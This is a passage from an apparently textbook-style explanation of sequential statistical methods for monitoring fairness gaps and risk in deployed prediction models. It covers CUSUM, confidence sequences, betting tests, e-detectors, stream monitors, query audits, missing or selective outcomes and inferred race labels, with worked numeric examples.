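A simple fix is to divide the 5% among the tests. One scheme gives half to the first test, a quarter to the second and so on, which leaves 0.005% for the tenth week and almost nothing for the fifty-second. Another makes the shares proportional to 1/i², where i is the number of the test, which leaves 0.03% for the tenth week and 0.001% for the fifty-second. Both keep the total chance of a false alarm below 5%, but they ignore the overlap between tests and so require more evidence than necessary. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that with the halving scheme, the interval did not narrow as data accumulated.

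A sequential test avoids this because it is designed for repeated checks. Three such methods are in common use. To see how they differ, suppose the gap is 0.02 for 100 weeks and 0.10 from then on, with no noise.

### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up how far the gap exceeds its baseline and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Each week the hospital computes

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + gap_t − baseline − slack)

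starting from S_0 = 0. The baseline is the gap in the first weeks of use, and the slack is an amount of widening that the hospital is willing to ignore. The total never falls below zero, so a long run of good weeks cannot build up credit that would hide later bad ones.

With a baseline of 0.02, a slack of 0.02 and a threshold of 0.15, each of the first 100 weeks would subtract 0.02, but the total stays at zero because it cannot go negative. After the change, the gap is 0.10, so each week adds 0.10 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.06. The total rises to 0.06, 0.12 and then 0.18, which sets off the alarm in the third week.

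A monitor could instead average the gap over all weeks since launch and raise an alarm when the average passes 0.05. After n weeks at the new level, the average is (100 × 0.02 + n × 0.10)/(100 + n), which passes 0.05 only in the 61st week. If the model had run well for 200 weeks instead of 100, the alarm would have come in the 121st, because a longer good record makes a plain average slower to reflect a change.

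Because the stream in this example has no noise, it shows how quickly CUSUM reacts but not how often it raises false alarms. With 50 returning patients per group each week, as in the opening example, a standard approximation gives an average run length of only about 12 weeks before a false alarm for the same slack and threshold. With 500 per group, it gives roughly a century. The formula for S_t does not adjust for noise, so the hospital can't interpret the threshold until it knows how noisy its weekly gap is. A later section covers choosing thresholds, which the *KAISEN* study examined for clinical scores.

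*E-detectors* explains that if the hospital knows how the data are distributed before and after the change, one version of CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any method with the same average run length. This version adds up the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each observation is under the distributions after and before the change. For normally distributed noise, this is equivalent to the formula above with the slack set to half the expected widening. The ideal slack is therefore 0.02 for a gap that rises from 0.02 to 0.06, and 0.04 for one that rises from 0.02 to 0.10.

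A hospital rarely knows either distribution. CUSUM also guarantees only that false alarms will be infrequent on average, and it is certain to raise one if it runs for long enough.

### Confidence sequences

Podkopaev and Ramdas wanted a stronger guarantee, with a fixed limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. They also wanted the monitor to ignore harmless shifts. Their method tracks the model's risk, meaning its average loss, where the loss might be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Any loss will do as long as it has an upper and a lower limit. Since the population may keep changing, they define a running risk, the average of the expected losses so far:

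R_t = (1/t) × (E[loss_1] + … + E[loss_t])

The monitor has three steps.

1. From labelled data collected before launch, compute an upper bound U on the original risk, allowing an error probability of δ/2.
2. After each new outcome, compute a lower bound L_t on the running risk. This bound comes from a confidence sequence, so the probability that it is ever too high is at most δ/2.
3. Raise an alarm if L_t > U + ε, where ε is the increase the hospital will tolerate.

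A false alarm can occur only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee holds for any kind of shift, even if outcomes arrive late and in batches.

The monitor is therefore conservative. In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 labelled cases to estimate the original error rate, which put U about 2.5 percentage points above the estimate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lower bound on the running error rate had to be more than about 7.5 points above that estimate to trigger an alarm.

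They also tested the monitor on a neural network that reads handwritten digits, feeding the network distorted images. Most of the distortions did little harm. Only moving the digit to a different position in the image consistently set off the alarm, though to a human eye this is arguably the mildest distortion. A monitor that looked only for changes in the inputs could not have ranked the distortions by harm.

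To follow a fairness gap rather than overall risk, a hospital can build one confidence sequence for each group and subtract. The cost is easiest to see with formulas from Cano and colleagues for a rate that stays constant. After t observations, an interval that has to be right at one chosen time extends this far on either side of the estimate:

√(log(2/δ) / 2t)

An interval that has to be right at all times extends this far:

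√(1.1 × [2 log(π log(t)/√6) + log(2/δ)] / t)

With δ = 5% and 1,000 patients, these come to 4.3 and 9.4 percentage points, so being able to check at any time makes the interval a little more than twice as wide. The interval for the gap between two groups is wider still. By these formulas, the hospital would need about 4,000 returning patients in each group to distinguish a 10-point gap from zero.

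The running risk is a plain average, so the method also has the plain average's weakness on the noise-free stream. With an alarm level of 0.05, even a monitor that measured the gap perfectly could not raise an alarm before the 61st week. That is acceptable for checking whether patients since launch have, on average, had worse service than the hospital promised, but it is a poor way to find out whether something broke last month.

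### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe an imaginary bettor who suspects that the model is unfair and starts with 1 unit of money. At each step, the bettor chooses a stake λ_t between −1 and 1, and then sees one prediction from each group. The bettor's wealth K becomes

K_t = K_(t−1) × [1 + λ_t × (Ŷ_A − Ŷ_B)]

To test for equal opportunity, each step uses one returning patient from each group, and Ŷ is 1 if the score flagged that patient. With a stake of 0.2, wealth rises by 20% if the score flagged only the patient from group A, falls by 20% if it flagged only the patient from group B, and stays the same otherwise. A negative stake is a bet on a gap in the other direction.

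If the score treats the groups equally, gains and losses balance and no strategy can be expected to make money. The alarm sounds when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. In a fair game, expected wealth stays at 1 even if the bettor stops on reaching 20. If more than 5% of bettors reached 20, average wealth would exceed 1, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how often the hospital checks.

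Now suppose the true positive rates are 70% and 60%. The bettor wins on 28% of pairs and loses on 18%. With the best fixed stake, about 0.22, wealth takes about 270 pairs on average to reach 20. In the readmission example, only one group B patient in ten returned, so this means about 2,700 group B patients. A real bettor doesn't know the best stake. Chugg and colleagues use an algorithm that starts at zero, learns from past results and never stakes more than half. They prove that the expected time to an alarm is, up to a constant factor, at most

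(1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²α))

where Δ is the true gap. Halving the gap makes the wait a little more than four times as long.

This basic test checks for any gap, so a hospital that launched with a known gap of 2 points would eventually get an alarm about it. Chugg and colleagues therefore also give a version that subtracts a tolerance ε from the difference in each bet. To cover both directions, the bettor plays two games at once, and the alarm sounds when wealth in either reaches 2/α. In the formula, Δ − ε replaces Δ. With a true gap of 10 points, a tolerance of 5 points makes the wait roughly four times as long as with no tolerance, and a tolerance of 9 points makes it more than a hundred times as long.

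The experiments used data on loan defaults, incomes and health insurance to compare betting with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. Repeating the permutation test on each new batch without a correction was sometimes faster than betting, but only with a false alarm rate above 50%. With the halving correction, the permutation test was usually slower than betting. When the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, betting stayed within its limit on false alarms, but even the corrected permutation test sometimes exceeded its limit, because permutation tests are valid only if the order of the data doesn't matter. Betting also works when some kinds of people are more likely than others to be sampled for the audit, provided the auditor can weight them correctly, although uneven sampling delays the alarm.

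Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use the same idea to monitor risk at each moment instead of the average since launch. At each step, the bettor's wealth changes by a factor of 1 + λ_t × (loss_t − ε). The hypothesis under test is that the expected loss never exceeds ε, so it becomes false as soon as the expected loss rises above ε, even if the average since launch takes months to do so. They run a separate test for each threshold the model's owner might use. If every threshold fails, changing the threshold won't help and the model needs an update. The guarantee holds for each threshold separately, so it doesn't cover a hospital that keeps switching to whichever threshold still looks safe.

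Like the running average, a betting test takes longer to detect a widening gap after a long period of small gaps. Suppose the bettor places one bet a week on the noise-free stream, with a stake of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.05. Each of the first 100 weeks multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.5 × (0.02 − 0.05) = 0.985, so wealth has fallen to 0.22 when the gap widens. It then grows by 2.5% a week and takes 183 weeks to reach 20, compared with 122 weeks for a bettor who started in the week of the change. The 61-week difference is the time needed to recover the wealth lost before the change. Both bettors are slow because they bet once a week instead of once for each pair of patients.

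### How e-detectors combine the two

It would be ideal to start betting in the week of the change, but nobody knows when that is. An e-detector, the method introduced in *E-detectors*, starts a new bettor at every step, each with 1 unit of money. If L_n is the factor by which the latest bet multiplies wealth, there are two ways to combine the bettors:

- **Sum:** M_n = L_n × (M_(n−1) + 1), the total wealth of all the bettors.
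- **Maximum:** M_n = L_n × max(M_(n−1), 1), the wealth of the richest bettor.

The second formula is CUSUM in multiplicative form. Taking the maximum with 1 lets the monitor drop old losses, as taking the maximum with zero does in the original. But L_n no longer has to be a likelihood ratio. It can come from any bet that doesn't make money on average before the change, so the hospital doesn't need to know the distribution of its data.

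The alarm sounds when M_n reaches 1/α, which makes the average run length at least 1/α. For the sum, the bettors bring 1 unit per step, and if nothing has changed, their expected total wealth at the alarm is at most the expected amount they brought. That total is at least 1/α when the alarm sounds, so the expected number of steps must be at least 1/α. For an average run length of at least 100 weeks with 50 pairs of patients a week, the hospital would set the threshold at 5,000. *E-detectors* recommends the sum over the maximum when the hospital doesn't know the distribution before the change, because at the same threshold the sum has the same guarantee and never alarms later.

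The paper's demonstration uses the Cleveland Cavaliers' winning and losing margins in basketball games from 2010 to 2018, which vary too much from season to season to fit a simple distribution. The only assumption was that no margin would exceed 80 points, and the detector's threshold guaranteed an average of at least 1,000 games between false alarms. It detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned.

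The hospital gives up the fixed limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It can restore that limit by giving the bettors less money, so that their starting sums total no more than 1. Late bettors then start with very little, and the detection delay grows with the monitor's age, though only logarithmically, whereas the delay of a running average grows in proportion to its age. For a monitor that will run for years, controlling the rate of false alarms is usually more sensible, since a hospital can investigate one every two years but cannot accept ever longer delays in detecting a real gap.

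The right stake depends on how far the gap will widen, which the hospital doesn't know either. The usual solution is to average several detectors with different stakes. According to the survey *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the number of detectors needed depends on the threshold and on how much conditions differ before and after the change. Confidence sequences are another option. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies them to Podkopaev and Ramdas's problem of harmful shifts and obtains an expected delay that is shorter when the risk increases more.

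### Monitors from formal verification

Researchers in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, approach fairness monitoring differently, starting with a precise language for stating what the monitor should measure. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents a language in which the user writes a fairness measure as arithmetic on probabilities. If Y means that a bank grants a loan, demographic parity is P(Y | A) − P(Y | B), and lawyers call the ratio P(Y | A) ÷ P(Y | B) disparate impact. The language can also express averages, such as the amount qualified students must spend on tuition to reach a college's admission cutoff.

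An algorithm builds the monitor from such an expression. The monitor computes an interval for each probability, then combines the intervals using the arithmetic in the expression. If the approval rate is between 50% and 60% in group A and between 40% and 50% in group B, the difference is between 0 and 20 points and the ratio is between 1 and 1.5. If each of the two intervals has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the combined result has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. An update took less than a millisecond in the reported experiments, so computing time is not an obstacle.

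The methods above mostly treat people as independent draws from a population. Henzinger and colleagues instead assume that the system is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next event depends only on the current state. The state may include variables hidden from the monitor, such as an applicant's credit score. To allow for hidden variables, they also assume that the chain has already settled into its long-run pattern and that the monitor's designer knows an upper limit on its mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state keeps affecting the chain.

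An example from Cano and colleagues shows why the mixing time matters. A system rarely switches between two coins, one that comes up heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. In the long run, heads and tails are equally common. But a monitor designed for independent tosses would report a bias with high confidence after a long run of mostly heads. The same error could occur when a bank's lending policy alternates between strict and lenient periods.

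Protecting against this mistake takes much more data. For a single event and a mixing time of τ steps, the formula used by Henzinger and colleagues requires 9τ times as much data as the one for independent observations. With τ = 10 and 10,000 observations, the interval for one point in time extends 13 percentage points either side of the estimate, compared with 1.4 for independent data. The interval that has to be right at all times extends 32 points either side, which is too wide for most fairness questions. If a hospital had to guess the mixing time, the guarantee would be only as reliable as that guess. A monitor that can observe the whole state gives much tighter intervals and needs fewer assumptions.

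Henzinger and colleagues also prove that an interval can be right with 95% probability at each time and still be certain to be wrong at some time. Their example is an interval for an endless series of fair coin tosses.

Another of their examples is about how to define fairness over time. A system picks one of the two biased coins at random and then tosses it forever. The system is fair on average over both choices, but every run is heavily biased one way or the other. They therefore define fairness by the run that the monitor observes. People turned down by a biased bank are no better off because the bank might equally well have favoured them.

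No monitor can usefully estimate a system's long-run behavior without some assumption about how the system changes. Cano and colleagues prove this with a coin that lands tails on every toss through step k and heads on every toss after that. After a million tails, a monitor cannot distinguish a coin that is about to switch from one that never will. The long-run share of heads is 100% if the coin switches and 0% if it never does. An interval that is correct in both cases must therefore run from 0% to 100%, which rules out nothing.

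Without assumptions, a monitor can report the exact share of approvals so far by counting them. It can make predictions if the approval rate is constant or the system is a suitable Markov chain. It can also follow a changing rate if the amount of each change is known. For instance, if every approval raises the next approval probability by a known amount, the monitor can subtract the accumulated changes, estimate the starting rate from what remains, and add the changes back. Cano and colleagues also study systems that alter decisions to keep a gap within limits, which is more a response to unfairness than a way of detecting it.

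### RTLola and FairMon

Real records seldom arrive as pairs of predictions. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, by Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), addresses this with RTLola, an event-stream monitoring language that engineers have used on unmanned aircraft. The paper's main case is COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending. In a simplified version of the COMPAS data, one row records that a defendant in group B received a low-risk score on 2 January 2013, and another records that the same person reoffended the next day. The rows before and after these two are about other people.

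The monitor opens a separate stream for each person and joins related events. It treats each person as one independent trial and uses these trials to estimate true and false positive rates by group. The specification includes time limits. COMPAS counts as right about a high-risk defendant if the person reoffends within two years, so the monitor can confirm a true positive as soon as a new offence appears but has to wait the full two years to confirm a false positive. On the real COMPAS data, the monitor raised an alert early in the stream. On artificial data about job applications and university seminars, where the researchers knew which systems were unfair, the monitor detected the unfair systems without too many false alarms and ran much faster than database queries.

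Writing these specifications was hard even for experts. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) adds probability operators to RTLola and a screen that plots the results live. Demographic parity now takes one line:

trigger abs(a.prob(given: g) − a.prob(given: ¬g)) > ε

Here a is the favourable decision, g means the person is in the group, and ¬g means they are not. The true positive part of the COMPAS specification shrank from 30 lines to 13.

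The second case study used a public database in which large online platforms must record their moderation decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act. The researchers compared the share of moderation that Google's app store automated in different languages in December 2025. The share stayed above 90% all month for Italian and English. For German, it was volatile, often falling below 80% but coming close to 100% at weekends. German-speaking reviewers who work on weekdays could explain this pattern, but the database doesn't record staffing. A difference in automation also doesn't show that any group got worse decisions, but it shows where an inspector might look, and an outsider could find it from public data.

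FairMon makes a fairness gap easy to specify and monitor, but its one-line trigger compares two observed rates without allowing for chance. If it runs after every decision, it has the same problem as the weekly test at the start of this section. The tool can pull early estimates towards a prior value while data are scarce, which reduces false alarms but sets no limit on them. It can also restrict the calculation to a recent window. On the noise-free stream, a ten-week average passes 0.05 in the fourth week after the change, nearly as fast as CUSUM. However, a short window contains fewer patients, so its estimate is noisier.

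### Auditing from outside with few queries

A regulator or a customer may have no access to the live stream at all and has to send the model test cases, perhaps at a cost for each. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, designed a test for this situation. After each query, it computes

Λ_t = log(best likelihood with a gap above δ / best likelihood with a gap of at most δ)

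where δ is now the permitted gap. The numerator uses whichever pair of group rates fits the answers best among all pairs that break the rule, and the denominator does the same for pairs that obey it. The auditor declares a violation if Λ_t reaches 2.77, declares compliance if it falls to −1.56, and otherwise sends another query, up to 4,000. The betting test has no counterpart to the second verdict. If its alarm stays silent, the model may be fair or the data may be too few.

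The researchers trained models on two sets of US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and compared men with women using a permitted gap of 5 points. They varied how much the auditor could see, from only the yes-or-no decision, to the model's probability score, to the logit, which is the raw number the model converts into that score. For demographic parity, the average number of queries per audit was as follows.

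| Data and model | True gap | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Community Survey, larger model | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| American Community Survey, smaller model | 8.9 points | 2,412 | 2,406 | 691 |
| Adult dataset, larger model | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| Adult dataset, smaller model | 17.1 points | 215 | 114 | 75 |

The size of the gap had the largest effect on the number of queries needed. With decisions only, a gap about 12 points over the limit took around 200 queries, while one about 4 points over took more than 2,000, and a quarter or more of the audits of the smaller gap ended without a verdict. Using logits cut the number of queries by roughly two-thirds in each row. But an audit of logits tests a different quantity, the difference in average logits, against its own limit. A model can exceed one limit but not the other, so part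 of the reduction may come from this change in what is tested.

For equal opportunity, access to more information didn't reliably help. On the Adult dataset, the true gaps were 7.5 and 8.2 points, and 80% and 70% of audits using only decisions ended without a verdict. This was partly because only people who actually earn more than $50,000 count towards this measure, which left 3,362 cases to query. Pitsiorlas and colleagues report that a fixed test on all 3,362 was right every time, whereas the sequential test was right in 20% to 30% of runs. This comparison is less damaging to the sequential test than it looks, because they had defined the right answer as the gap in those same 3,362 cases, so a test that used all of them could not be wrong.

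Their test also lacks the guarantee that betting provides. It borrows its two limits from a classical test that compares two fully specified hypotheses, whereas "a gap above 5 points" covers many possible gaps. The researchers present the limits as working values and report how often the test erred in 20 runs of each audit. When the test used only decisions, its only errors were false accusations, which occurred in 10% of the equal opportunity audits of a model with a true gap of 0.9 points. An auditor whose finding might lead to a fine would want a firmer bound on that error, and a betting test with a tolerance gives one, provided the auditor draws the test cases at random.

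## Missing outcomes, unknown group membership and small groups

The tests above need each person's outcome and group, and enough people in every group. Waiting for more data solves the problem of small groups, but if outcomes or group labels are missing for particular kinds of people, the estimate stays wrong however many cases arrive.

### Late outcomes

Suppose the readmission score flags 80% of the patients who return within ten days but only 50% of those who return later, because the sickest patients are easier to identify and return sooner. In group A two-thirds of returns are early, and in group B one-third. The true positive rates are then 70% and 60%, so the equal opportunity gap is 10 percentage points. A monitor that evaluates each batch of patients after ten days includes only the early returns, so it measures a rate of 80% in both groups and reports no gap.

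Counting patients only after the full 30 days have passed, even if they came back on day two, removes the distortion but adds 30 days to every detection delay. For COMPAS, which has a two-year window, the same rule would add two years. In the meantime, a monitor can track demographic parity, which can be calculated without outcomes.

### Outcomes known only for approved people

A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) notes that a bank that tests its model on past borrowers learns nothing about how the model performs on people the bank has turned away.

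Suppose 600 applicants in each of two groups would repay a loan. The bank approves 480 of them in group A and 360 in group B, so the true positive rates are 80% and 60%. But the bank records repayment only by people it approved, so the true positive rate measured on its records is 100% in both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the equal opportunity gap, which is the difference in true positive rates, is always zero among approved applicants. The accuracy gap among approved applicants can also be zero when the gap among all applicants is not.

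The usual way round this is to fit a model to the approved applicants and use it to predict what the rejected ones would have done, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls reject inference by extrapolation. Valdrighi and colleagues derive how errors in those predictions distort the result. For each group,

measured TPR = true TPR × (1 − r × e / q)

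where r is the share of the group that the bank rejects, e is the average amount by which the model overestimates repayment among them, and q is the share of the whole group that repays once the predictions have filled the gaps.

Suppose the bank rejects 500 applicants in group A and 625 in group B. The model correctly predicts that 120 of those rejected in group A would repay, but it predicts only 90 in group B, where 240 would. Because of this underestimate, group B's measured true positive rate is 360/(360 + 90) = 80% instead of the true 60%. Group A's rate is also 80%, so the bank looks fair despite a real gap of 20 points. (In the formula, r = 0.625, e = −0.24 and q = 0.45, which multiplies the true 60% by 1.33.)

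Valdrighi and colleagues also give conditions that limit the true gap. For example, the true accuracy gap is at most 10 points if the measured gap is at most 5 points and r × e differs between the groups by at most 5 points. Equal opportunity needs stricter limits. But e is hard to estimate because it concerns people whose outcomes nobody has seen. The bank can estimate it by giving extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones, but this fails if the bank always rejects a certain kind of applicant, because no approved applicants resemble them. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that encourages some exploration, which in lending means approving applicants whom the bank would otherwise reject. In partly simulated settings, its fairness and performance came close to those of an algorithm with access to every true outcome. A bank that did this would lose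 money on defaults, but it would have direct evidence of whether such applicants repay.

Without such evidence, even the direction of the error is hard to guess. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) found that inaccurate labels that raised the disadvantaged group's apparent fraud rate made models less fair, while those that lowered it made models fairer.

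### Outcomes changed by the model's advice

A readmission score is meant to prompt care that prevents readmissions. If it flags a patient and a nurse's visits keep that patient out of hospital, the records show a false alarm. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, point out that when clinicians tend to treat the patients a score flags, its positive predictive value looks worse than it is, while its negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who stay well, looks better.

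The effect on a fairness gap depends on how well the treatment works in each group. Suppose that in each group 200 patients would return without help and the score flags 120 of them, a true positive rate of 60%. Home visits prevent half of the flagged returns in group A and a quarter in group B. The records then show 60 flagged and 80 unflagged returns in group A, a measured true positive rate of 43%, and 90 flagged and 80 unflagged returns in group B, a rate of 53%. The measured rate is 10 points lower for group A, even though the score is equally good for both groups and group A benefits more from the visits.

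The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A hospital may be more willing to readmit an emergency patient whom the score had already marked as high-risk, which makes the score look more accurate.

One way to avoid the problem is to monitor only untreated patients, whose outcomes the advice did not alter. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that overall accuracy among these patients is misleading. Most of them are low-risk, and the mix changes as clinicians come to trust the score more or less. Calibration is safer, because it compares patients with the same score. A monitor can use it if either of two conditions holds:

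- among patients with the same score, the decision to treat is unrelated to how the patient would have fared without treatment; or
- the decision is related to it, but the resulting bias stays constant over time.

A constant bias cancels out when we compare return rates over time. Suppose patients with a score of 30% would return 30% of the time if untreated. Nurses pick the frailest for home visits, so only 25% of the untreated patients return. If this observed rate later rises to 35% and the nurses still choose in the same way, the underlying risk has risen by 10 points. A fairness monitor would need the bias to be constant within each group. Even then, it could show how much the gap between groups had changed but not how large it was. The hospital cannot confirm from its records alone that the bias is constant, either overall or within each group.

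Feng and colleagues used this approach on a calculator for nausea and vomiting after surgery. A version that was not retrained set off an alarm during the Covid pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. They also warn that trusting a model too much can delay detection when it goes wrong. If clinicians treat nearly everyone the score flags, hardly any untreated high-risk patients remain to check the score against.

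Feng and colleagues (2023) also consider randomly assigning patients to follow-up or ordinary discharge, which makes the treated and untreated groups comparable. Denying visits to patients who seem to need them is hard to defend, but a hospital with more flagged patients than nursing places could allocate some places by lottery.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Sometimes true outcomes are obtainable but expensive, as when a doctor has to review each record or a person has to judge each chatbot reply. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor to this situation. A second model supplies synthetic labels, which are guesses at the right answers, for many cases. A few true labels then correct its bias. At each step, the estimated risk is

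η × (average loss on unlabelled cases, using synthetic labels)
+ (average loss on labelled cases, using true labels)
− η × (average loss on the same labelled cases, using synthetic labels)

η sets how much the estimate relies on the synthetic labels. Suppose η = 1 and the deployed model's error rate on 1,000 unlabelled cases is 12% when measured against synthetic labels. On 100 cases with true labels, its error rate is 18% against the true labels and 13% against the synthetic ones. The synthetic labels therefore understate the error rate by 5 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 12 + (18 − 13) = 17%.

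On average, the two terms with synthetic labels cancel, so the estimate is unbiased however poor those labels are. Good synthetic labels make it less noisy. The monitor sets η from past data. If the synthetic losses are unrelated to the true ones, the best η is zero and the estimate uses only the true labels. The alarm rule and the limit on false alarms are the same as Podkopaev and Ramdas's.

The measured gain from predicted labels was useful but modest. Zhang and colleagues monitored an image classifier as its pictures became noisier, with one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per step. The true risk passed the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised its alarm at about step 760, and a monitor with only the true labels did so at about step 800. A third monitor, which used no true labels, raised no alarm in the period tested. For a language model answering questions that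 suddenly became harder, the risk passed the limit at step 280. The prediction-powered monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, and the monitor with only true labels at about step 530. Better labels from GPT-4.1, with η adjusted over time, brought the alarm forward to about step 450. The standard setting in these experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is generous, and a stricter setting would lengthen all the delays.

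Zhang and colleagues tested overall risk, not fairness gaps. It would be simple to apply the method to an accuracy gap by making one estimate per group, though each group would need its own true labels. Equal opportunity is harder because it divides one average by another, and both depend on the missing outcomes.

The guarantee also requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of current traffic. Approved borrowers are not a random sample of applicants, and patients who return early are not a random sample of all who return. The method suits an organisation that can choose which cases to check, but it does not fix records in which the model's decisions determined which outcomes became known.

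### Monitoring without any outcomes

Label-free methods look for signs of failure in the inputs and the model's predictions. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, which uses disagreement between models. During training, the model learns a range of plausible settings for its last layer instead of a single one. The monitor draws many alternative versions of the model from that range and records the largest share of cases on which any one version disagrees with the deployed model. It first does this repeatedly on data like the training data to establish how much disagreement is normal. It then raises an alarm if disagreement on a new batch is higher than in, say, 90% of those earlier runs.

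D3M detected real declines in performance in 99% of trials on tissue images from new hospitals and 69% of trials on heart disease records, using batches of 50 cases. With batches of 20 heart disease records, it detected the decline in 25% of trials, and results varied widely between runs. On records from general hospital wards, a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 did worse as older patients were added to the test data, and D3M detected this. It raised few alarms when the patients just came from later years and performance had hardly changed.

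Nguyen and colleagues prove limits on false and missed alarms, but only under assumptions about the kind of shift. Some such assumption is necessary because pure concept drift leaves the inputs unchanged, so a method that uses only inputs and predictions cannot detect it. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier label-free versions of the risk monitor assume instead that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, which is hard to check without outcomes.

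FairCanary, a monitoring system that Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022) describe in *FairCanary*, compares groups directly. It ranks the scores in each group, divides them into equal-sized bins, such as the lowest tenth, and computes for each bin

QDD = average score in group 1 − average score in group 2

Quantile demographic disparity (QDD), unlike demographic parity, requires no cut-off between favourable and unfavourable scores. The demonstration uses a made-up model that predicts starting salaries for 20,000 job seekers a day. On the second day, a simulated bug records every woman with a postgraduate degree as an ordinary graduate, which cuts her predicted salary by $20,000. With a single bin, the reported QDD went from $156 to −$8,677. The direction is right, but the size is puzzling, because if 20% of women are postgraduates, as in the set-up, their average should fall by only about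 $4,000. A test based on the ratio of the groups' pass rates detected the problem at only one of three salary cut-offs.

QDD cannot detect errors. In the opening example, the score flagged 105 patients in group B, 60 correctly and 45 wrongly. If it later flags 105 again but only 30 correctly, the true positive rate has fallen from 60% to 30%, yet the distribution of scores may be the same. A difference in scores between groups also doesn't prove unfairness, because the groups' risks may really differ. Ghosh and colleagues call disparities computed without true outcomes best-case approximations and recommend using QDD alongside measures that need outcomes. QDD is good at catching a broken data feed within a day, while the hospital has to wait a month to learn about readmissions.

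### Asking people or inferring their group

Asking people is the most direct way to learn their group, but many do not answer, and US lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages. LinkedIn has self-reported race or ethnicity for about 6% of its US members. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that the company tried to correct for who had chosen to answer. The corrected estimates had the right direction, but their size was hard to pin down.

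The common substitute in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which infers race from surname and address:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (the same product summed over all races)

Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and that an area is home to 0.03% of the country's Black residents and 0.01% of its White residents. Someone with that surname who lives there is Black with probability (0.4 × 0.03)/(0.4 × 0.03 + 0.6 × 0.01) = 67%. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false wherever relatives live near one another.

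An auditor can then assign each person to the most likely group or weight them by probability, so that someone with a 0.67 probability of being Black and a 0.33 probability of being White counts toward both groups in those proportions. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) found that when auditors assign people to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a threshold, the estimated gap depends strongly on the threshold. Weighting by probability avoids that choice, and its bias is easier to reason about, but the estimate is still biased in general.

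### How wrong labels change a gap

If labelling errors are random within each group, they always shrink the gap. With two groups,

measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

where a and b are the shares of people labelled A and B who really belong to those groups. If a = 90% and b = 74%, a true gap of 10 points shows up as 6.4. This matters for a monitor because the shares may change. If people move house and b falls to 60%, the measured gap drops to 5 points, and the monitor registers an improvement that never happened.

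In real data, errors in inferred group membership are not random. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) linked the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had stated their race, to car insurance prices. They also inferred each voter's race from first name, surname and address. Of the voters labelled Black by this inference, 74% had described themselves as Black and 22% as White. Of the voters who had described themselves as Black, 32% were labelled White.

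By self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than White voters. To isolate the effect of mixing the groups, the researchers first gave everyone the average premium of their true group and then regrouped them by inferred race. Compared with White voters' true average, the average premium was now $2.08 higher in the group labelled Black, because it contained many White voters, and $0.37 higher in the group labelled White, which reduced the gap to $1.71.

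With actual premiums instead of group averages, however, the inferred labels gave a gap of $3.42, well above the true one. This is probably because the labelling errors depend on where people live. The method tends to assign people to the largest local group, so it is likely to label a Black voter in a mostly White area as White and a White voter in a mostly Black area as Black. If premiums are higher in mostly Black areas, these errors tend to move people with high premiums into the Black group and people with low premiums into the White group, which widens the gap. The gap was still too large after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, at $2.27 by inferred race compared with $1.74 by self-reported race.

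Using inferred race is unusually likely to inflate the measured disparity in this case. The premiums are averages for a standard driver and vary only by postcode, age and sex, so address determines much of both the price and the inferred race. A readmission score depends less directly on address, so using inferred race might shrink the measured disparity overall. Xin and colleagues recommend treating tests on inferred race as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination.

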